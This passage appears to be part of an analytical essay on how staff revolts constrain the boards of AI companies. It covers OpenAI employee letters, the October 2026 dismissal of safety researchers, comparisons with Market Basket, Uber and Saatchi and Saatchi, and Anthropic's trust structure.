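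*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter that the 394 OpenAI employees signed, had more than 1,100 signatures from across the industry. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signers did not threaten to resign, and OpenAI's board could not have met their request alone. Signing became less risky as the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown too. The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees worry about the pace of development, but weak evidence that they would oppose their own management.

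A dispute over political spending that spring had a more direct result. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's links to the super PAC. Internal messages obtained by Lovely (2026) and reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* show that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on OpenAI's political activity on 1 June. The published post distanced the company from the super PAC, and employees were pleased with it.

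In the article's title, Lovely credits the staff with making Brockman retreat. They did so without a collective walkout, which suggests that management takes current employees' objections seriously even when few jobs are at stake. But the concession mostly concerned the company's public position. Transformer found that one of the super PAC's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say", although OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the group.

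The political dispute also continued. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. Together they gave less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to Leading the Future, and employees had less influence over elections through donations than they had over the company's statement.

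### The dismissals of October 2026

Staff who speak up can also lose their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine what happened. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter popularized.

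OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed the three researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

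The three give a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him only verbally and without details that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI told Wang that she was fired over her access to an executive's email. She said that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes.

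On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. They also said that Balesni had discussed his outside work with directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They urged OpenAI to keep giving outside evaluators access, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with other safety organizations.

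The researchers' account is more detailed than OpenAI's, but they have reputations to defend, and the company may have evidence it cannot publish. The disagreement seems to be largely about whether their conduct was allowed. They acknowledge that they communicated closely with outsiders or had access to an executive's messages, but argue that their duties and the company's practices permitted it. OpenAI has not publicly described any particular violation, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rules were clear or the punishment was fair.

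The Safety and Security Committee is better placed to judge, because it could ask for the investigation's records and speak to all three. It has a good reason to do so even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak and colleagues warn that employees are now afraid to speak. If employees think talking to evaluators or directors could end their careers, the board will have to rely more on what executives choose to tell it.

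The letter ends with a slogan from the 2023 revolt, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", but the reports by Forlini, Chan and NPR don't mention any colleagues threatening to leave unless OpenAI rehired the three. Management could dismiss the safety researchers and keep the rest of its staff, which the directors had been unable to do when they dismissed the chief executive in 2023.

### How each kind of walkout affects the board

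The reason for a walkout matters as much to the board as its size. Employees who threaten to leave in support of management make it riskier for the board to overrule executives. A threat to leave unless the company acts more safely makes it riskier to defer to them, and directors who already want to restrain management can use that threat as an argument.

Suppose a board values the company at 100 and thinks delaying a model would gain 5. It sees a 20% chance that people who want the release will leave over the delay, which would reduce the company's value by 40. The expected loss of 8 exceeds the gain of 5, so the board should allow the release. Now suppose 300 researchers say they will leave if the model comes out. The board thinks there is a 50% chance that they mean it and that their departure would reduce the company's value by 15, an expected loss of 7.5. Delaying the model would avoid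 that loss and still gain 5, for a total benefit of 12.5. That exceeds the expected loss of 8, so the board should now delay.

If only 14 people made the same threat and their departure would cause a loss of 1, the benefit of the delay would rise to 5.5, and the board should still allow the release. In this example, the safety group's threat changes the decision only if the expected loss is more than 3.

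If Anthropic promised jobs to the 300, their threat would be more believable, but directors who trusted Anthropic as much as OpenAI would fear it less. If Anthropic preserved 90% of the departing capability, the loss would fall from 15 to 1.5, which would not justify the delay even if the departures were certain. Directors who put OpenAI's own success first would still count a loss of 15.

The researchers would also have to speak up before the board decided. Once they had resigned, delaying the model might not bring them back, and the board would have lost the people most able to tell it whether the model was dangerous. If the directors agreed with management, a safety walkout would limit the board's power just as any other walkout would.

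In a dispute over the chief executive, staff who supported the board could help it most by promising to stay. If a few hundred researchers publicly committed to working under a new chief executive, a walkout could do less damage, and undecided colleagues might be persuaded to wait. Nobody knows how many of the 23 employees who had not signed the 2023 letter agreed with the directors.

The board could not assume that safety staff would make such a promise. Campbell, for example, signed the 2023 letter out of concern for safety. The 394 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might be equally divided over a dismissal, especially since Altman has also supported a slowdown. Directors who wanted their help would need to know these employees before the dispute began and be able to tell them why the board had acted.

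## Other boards that faced staff revolts, and ways to withstand one

OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 before many people had left, so nobody knows what a full walkout would have done. Boards at other companies have held out longer. The most useful comparison is Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, because its directors removed the same chief executive twice. They lost the dispute over the 2014 removal but won the one over the 2025 removal.

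### Market Basket in 2014

In 2014 Market Basket had 71 stores, 25,000 non-union employees, and no debt. Relatives of the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, held 50.5% of the shares and wanted to remove him. The board they controlled dismissed him on 23 June and put two outsiders in charge.

According to *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), most of the 200 head-office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 drivers stopped work on 18 July. They made up at most 2.3% of the workforce, but without them the stores got almost no deliveries. Store employees picketed in their own time and asked customers to shop elsewhere. Customers did, and some suppliers stopped selling to the chain. Within two weeks, sales had fallen by more than 90%.

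The board dismissed eight managers it suspected of leading the protest. The new chief executives set two deadlines for returning to work, which staff ignored, and held a job fair that few people attended. The protesters had no legal protection because American labour law does not cover a demand for an executive's return, the labour relations scholar Kate Bronfenbrenner told WBUR (2014). According to Fortune's *What the Market basket deal says about American workers* (2014), 68 of the 71 store managers still signed a statement that they would work for nobody but the executive they wanted back.

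No rival had offered these people jobs, but they didn't need an offer because they meant to return to their old ones. They only had to manage without pay in the meantime, and an online appeal raised $93,000 for the warehouse workers and drivers, about $250 each. OpenAI's researchers could also stop work without resigning. They would not need a company like Microsoft to hire them all, though the board could dismiss them.

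Market Basket was poorly prepared for a long dispute. In 2013 its board had voted to pay shareholders $300 million, or 60% of the company's spare cash. The remaining $200 million or so would have covered about five months of normal wages if the company had spent it on nothing else. Waging Nonviolence's *Non-union Market Basket workers bring a complicated victory for labor* (2014) puts the loss at $10 million a day, which must mean lost sales, since the company normally sold about $12.6 million of goods a day. At that rate, the company lost $400 million in sales over the 40 days of the walkout.

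On 27 August the relatives agreed to sell their shares to Arthur T. and his sisters for $1.6 billion, and he returned. The relatives held a majority of the votes throughout, but their fortune was shrinking and they had a willing buyer. OpenAI's Foundation could hardly settle a dispute by selling control to a dismissed chief executive, because it must first notify California's attorney general.

### Uber in 2017

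Investors in the ride-hailing company Uber forced out its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, after months of scandals that included allegations of sexual harassment. Five investors, who held about 40% of the votes according to SiliconANGLE (2017), asked him to resign in a letter on 20 June 2017. Kalanick had about 16%, according to Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), from a lawsuit that one of the five later brought against him. Axios' *Group of Uber investors wants a new CEO* reported doubts that the investors could remove him without help from another early Uber leader. He resigned that day, so they did not have to try.

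More than 1,100 employees then signed a petition in under 12 hours. Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* includes the petition's text and reports that the signers made up nearly 10% of the staff, not counting drivers. They asked for Kalanick's return "in an operational role" but did not threaten to leave, which in Hirschman's terms is voice without exit. Kalanick also kept a seat on the board, so his supporters had not lost him entirely.

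Uber's investors were divided. In August some shareholders asked Benchmark to leave the board and said they had buyers for three-quarters of its stake, then worth nearly $9 billion, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Shareholders Defend Former CEO And Ask Rebel Investor To Leave Board*. Benchmark defended its position in a letter to employees, Fortune (2017) reported. Uber had no successor ready when Kalanick resigned, but later hired Dara Khosrowshahi. Staff did not walk out, so Uber never had to find out how long it could last without them.

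### Market Basket in 2025

Arthur T. ran Market Basket for another decade and resisted supervision by its board. His three sisters, who owned about 60% of the company, gradually replaced his allies with outside directors. In spring 2025 these directors heard that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout.

The Delaware judge Travis Laster describes their preparations in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026). In January one director asked a possible interim chief executive whether he would serve. Two directors also asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out, and he doubted they would. The outside directors hired their own lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded Arthur T.'s remaining ally. On 28 May they suspended Arthur T. on full pay, together with his lieutenants, while a law firm investigated.

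The directors gave public reasons immediately. One told WBUR (2025) that the board had made several requests of Arthur T. the year before, such as preparing an annual budget, and that he had met none of them. The company promised that pay, benefits and its popular profit-sharing plan would not change.

*What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025) reported that two weeks after the suspension no clear leader had emerged, and that one head-office worker found the atmosphere more hostile than in 2014. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to win support, until a court ordered them to stop. A newspaper column called for a boycott. In July the company dismissed two executives loyal to Arthur T., according to GBH's *Without Artie T., Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025).

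But employees kept working. The board dismissed Arthur T. in September and made the finance chief interim chief executive. That December The Salem News (2025) found all 22 checkout lines busy at one of the largest stores. Laster ruled in April 2026 that the directors had acted in good faith, and wrote that the company was performing well.

The directors may have prevented a walkout by suspending its likely organizers on the first day. In 2014, most of the organizers kept their jobs for more than three weeks after the dismissal. The promise about profit-sharing probably helped too. Employees may also have had less money to fall back on, as a former part-time worker suggested to the Concord Monitor (2025). But if the retired executive was right, no walkout would have succeeded anyway, and the preparations mattered less.

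### When staff left and the board held firm

At Saatchi and Saatchi, the advertising agency that Rajan and Zingales used as an example, executives and clients actually left, following Maurice Saatchi to a new agency. The directors did not take him back. They kept control of the company, but it was worth less without those people.

| Case | Staff involved | Ready destination | People with money | Reasons and successor | Result |
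|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 97% threatened to leave | Microsoft | Mostly for the chief executive | One phrase, two interim chiefs in three days | He returned |
| Market Basket, 2014 | About 2% stopped work, many others protested | None | Majority owners against him, the rest for him | Brief reasons, two outsiders ready | He returned as majority owner |
| Uber, 2017 | Nearly 10% signed, without a threat | None | Divided, but five large investors against him | Well-known scandals, no successor | He stayed out |
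| Market Basket, 2025 | No mass walkout | None | Majority owners against him | Detailed reasons, an interim chief approached | He stayed out |
| Saatchi and Saatchi, 1990s | Key executives left | A new agency | Large investors against him | Dispute over pay and direction, succession plan unclear | He stayed out |

The number of protesters is a poor guide to the result. Market Basket's warehouse staff and drivers stopped work the company needed every day, so they did far more damage than Uber's protesters, who were a much larger share of their company's employees. Uber managed without a successor and Market Basket's two outsiders failed, so having a successor was neither necessary nor enough to withstand a revolt.

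In all three cases where the board held firm, important investors or owners wanted the chief executive gone. OpenAI's board cannot count on such support, because the company's investors may prefer the chief executive. However, support from majority owners did not save Market Basket's board in 2014, and five well-known cases cannot establish a general rule.

### What a board could prepare

A successor whom employees respect gives them a reason to stay. But such people are often close to the chief executive and may change sides, as Murati did. An outsider is less likely to change sides but may have no support among the staff. Directors could review emergency successors every year, so that asking about one would not reveal a plan to remove the chief executive. Chief executives usually take part in these reviews, though, and can influence the choice.

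Directors also need reasons they can publish. Market Basket's list of requests was useful because anyone could understand a missing budget, whereas OpenAI's staff had to guess what "not consistently candid" meant. A paid suspension gives directors time to check their evidence before making a final decision, but it also gives the chief executive time to fight back (15 weeks in Arthur T.'s case). Publishing too much can expose the employees who supplied the evidence, and mistakes damage the board's credibility. One Market Basket director told a newspaper that Arthur T. had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than lose control, then admitted at the trial that he had heard this secondhand.

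Suppliers could agree in advance to provide the same service for a year, whoever runs the company. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella testified he had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", so a supplier may be willing to support directors who explain themselves. But Nadella was also preparing to hire those employees. A supplier's promise not to hire them would protect the board better, although American competition law often forbids such agreements.

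Retention grants could reward people for staying under any chief executive. Paying 300 key researchers $5 million each after a year would cost $1.5 billion, about 1.5% of OpenAI's cash in September 2026. If all 4,500 employees demanded the same, it would cost $22.5 billion. The grants would not hold people with nine-figure offers, and a chief executive can also use money to win loyalty. Shortly before his suspension, Arthur T. had the company pay employees $15 million to thank them for supporting him in 2014. That was only about $500 each, but the directors took it as an attempt to secure the employees' loyalty.

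Directors need lawyers and advisers who do not report to management. *There's Only One Boss* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's analysis of the Market Basket ruling, concludes that a careful process often decides such cases. But the ruling came almost 11 months after the suspension, and OpenAI's crisis lasted five days. Market Basket's directors used one law firm both to advise them and to investigate Arthur T., which gave his supporters a reason to distrust the firm's findings. At OpenAI, even forming a separate committee could alert Altman, who sits on the Foundation's board.

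A regulator could confirm publicly that the board was acting within its powers, and the attorneys general now have a formal role at OpenAI. But a regulator could not make staff work, and elected officials may side with a popular chief executive. In 2014, when Market Basket's warehouse staff refused to work, 17 Massachusetts lawmakers urged shoppers to boycott the chain, and the governors of two states tried to broker a settlement.

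A board may be able to withstand a staff revolt by combining preparations that would be too weak on their own. In the earlier example, the board's decision was worth 40, and an 80% chance of losing 70 gave an expected loss of 56. If retention grants cut the chance of a walkout to 60%, the expected loss falls to 42. If a trusted successor instead cuts the damage from a walkout to 60, the expected loss falls to 48. Both figures are still above 40, but the two measures together cut the expected loss to 36, so the board can hold firm.

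### What Toner and McCauley concluded

Two of the directors who dismissed Altman now trust regulation more than better boards. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) write that they joined cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure but now believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". McCauley said at the 2026 trial that she had increasingly doubted, before the dismissal, whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

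Their explanation is incomplete, because profit explains the investors' behaviour but only part of the staff's. Sutskever and Campbell wanted Altman back because they feared what would happen to OpenAI without him. Blaming the structure also draws attention away from the directors' own mistakes. Still, outside rules would help with one problem the directors faced, which was giving staff evidence that did not depend on a colleague's private complaints. Toner later called for audits of AI companies and a system for reporting incidents, like the one for plane crashes, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*. A board could then show staff an auditor's findings.

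A separate proposal in Lawfare would insulate a company's internal overseers from the profit motive and the corporate hierarchy. This might make them more willing to act, but it would not make employees less likely to leave. OpenAI's directors had to give way in 2023 even though investors had no power to dismiss them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, now a listed company, divides power differently from OpenAI. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and can remove four of the seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the other three directors, as Stokel-Walker explains.

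This protects the company well against a voting challenge, because outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders and the founders cannot elect a majority of the board. But neither rule stops employees from leaving. If the trust's four directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the staff could threaten to follow him, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman. The founders would be unusually well placed to lead such a revolt, since several of them left OpenAI together to start Anthropic.

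The trust would make such a dispute harder for staff to win, because they would have to persuade the trustees as well as the directors. OpenAI's directors could give up their seats in negotiations in 2023 because they chose their successors. Anthropic's directors could resign, but the trustees would decide who took the four seats. The trustees would still face the same prospect of a company without researchers. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that expressly leaves decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

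Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, despite their different structures. She attributes this largely to their need for capital. Their need for scarce researchers has the same effect whenever those researchers own shares.

### Should staff be able to stop a board?

A board that holds out against a revolt may be wrong, although holding out has counted as a success so far. If OpenAI's self-appointed directors dismissed a good chief executive by mistake, a staff revolt might be the only quick way to correct the error. Fried and Reiter have a similar worry about investors. They warn regulators not to expect many companies to give guardians of a mission the power to override investors, at least without a "kill switch" to remove that power.

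Employees also know things that part-time directors don't. Market Basket's store managers had worked there for 34 years on average, and they thought Arthur T.'s low prices and generous pay had made it successful. They seem to have been right about the business. By 2025 the company had grown from 71 stores to about 90, and its annual revenue had risen from $4.6 billion to almost $8 billion.

But the employees had less reason to care how Arthur T. treated the board. He kept withholding information from directors after his return, and a decade later a different board dismissed him. The company has had good results since then, which suggests that he was less indispensable than staff had believed, though the results cover only a short period.

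Staff are a less reliable check on the board at an AI company than at a supermarket. A supermarket's employees and customers suffer directly if its board makes a bad choice, and both joined the protest in 2014. If OpenAI released a dangerous model, many of the people harmed would have no part in a walkout, while employees' shares might gain value from the release. Staff could therefore correct an overly cautious board more easily than a reckless one.

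A mistaken dismissal could also be corrected without a walkout. A court would be little help, because Laster asked whether Market Basket's directors had acted rationally and in good faith, not whether they had made the best decision. Suspending the chief executive with pay is more promising. During the suspension, an investigator chosen by neither side could question him and the staff, and employees could give their views in a secret ballot. The directors could still reinstate him if the case against him collapsed.

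If most of the staff still wanted to leave after hearing the evidence, the board would have good reason to reconsider. It would learn more from that threat than from the letter of November 2023, which nearly everyone signed without knowing why the directors had acted.
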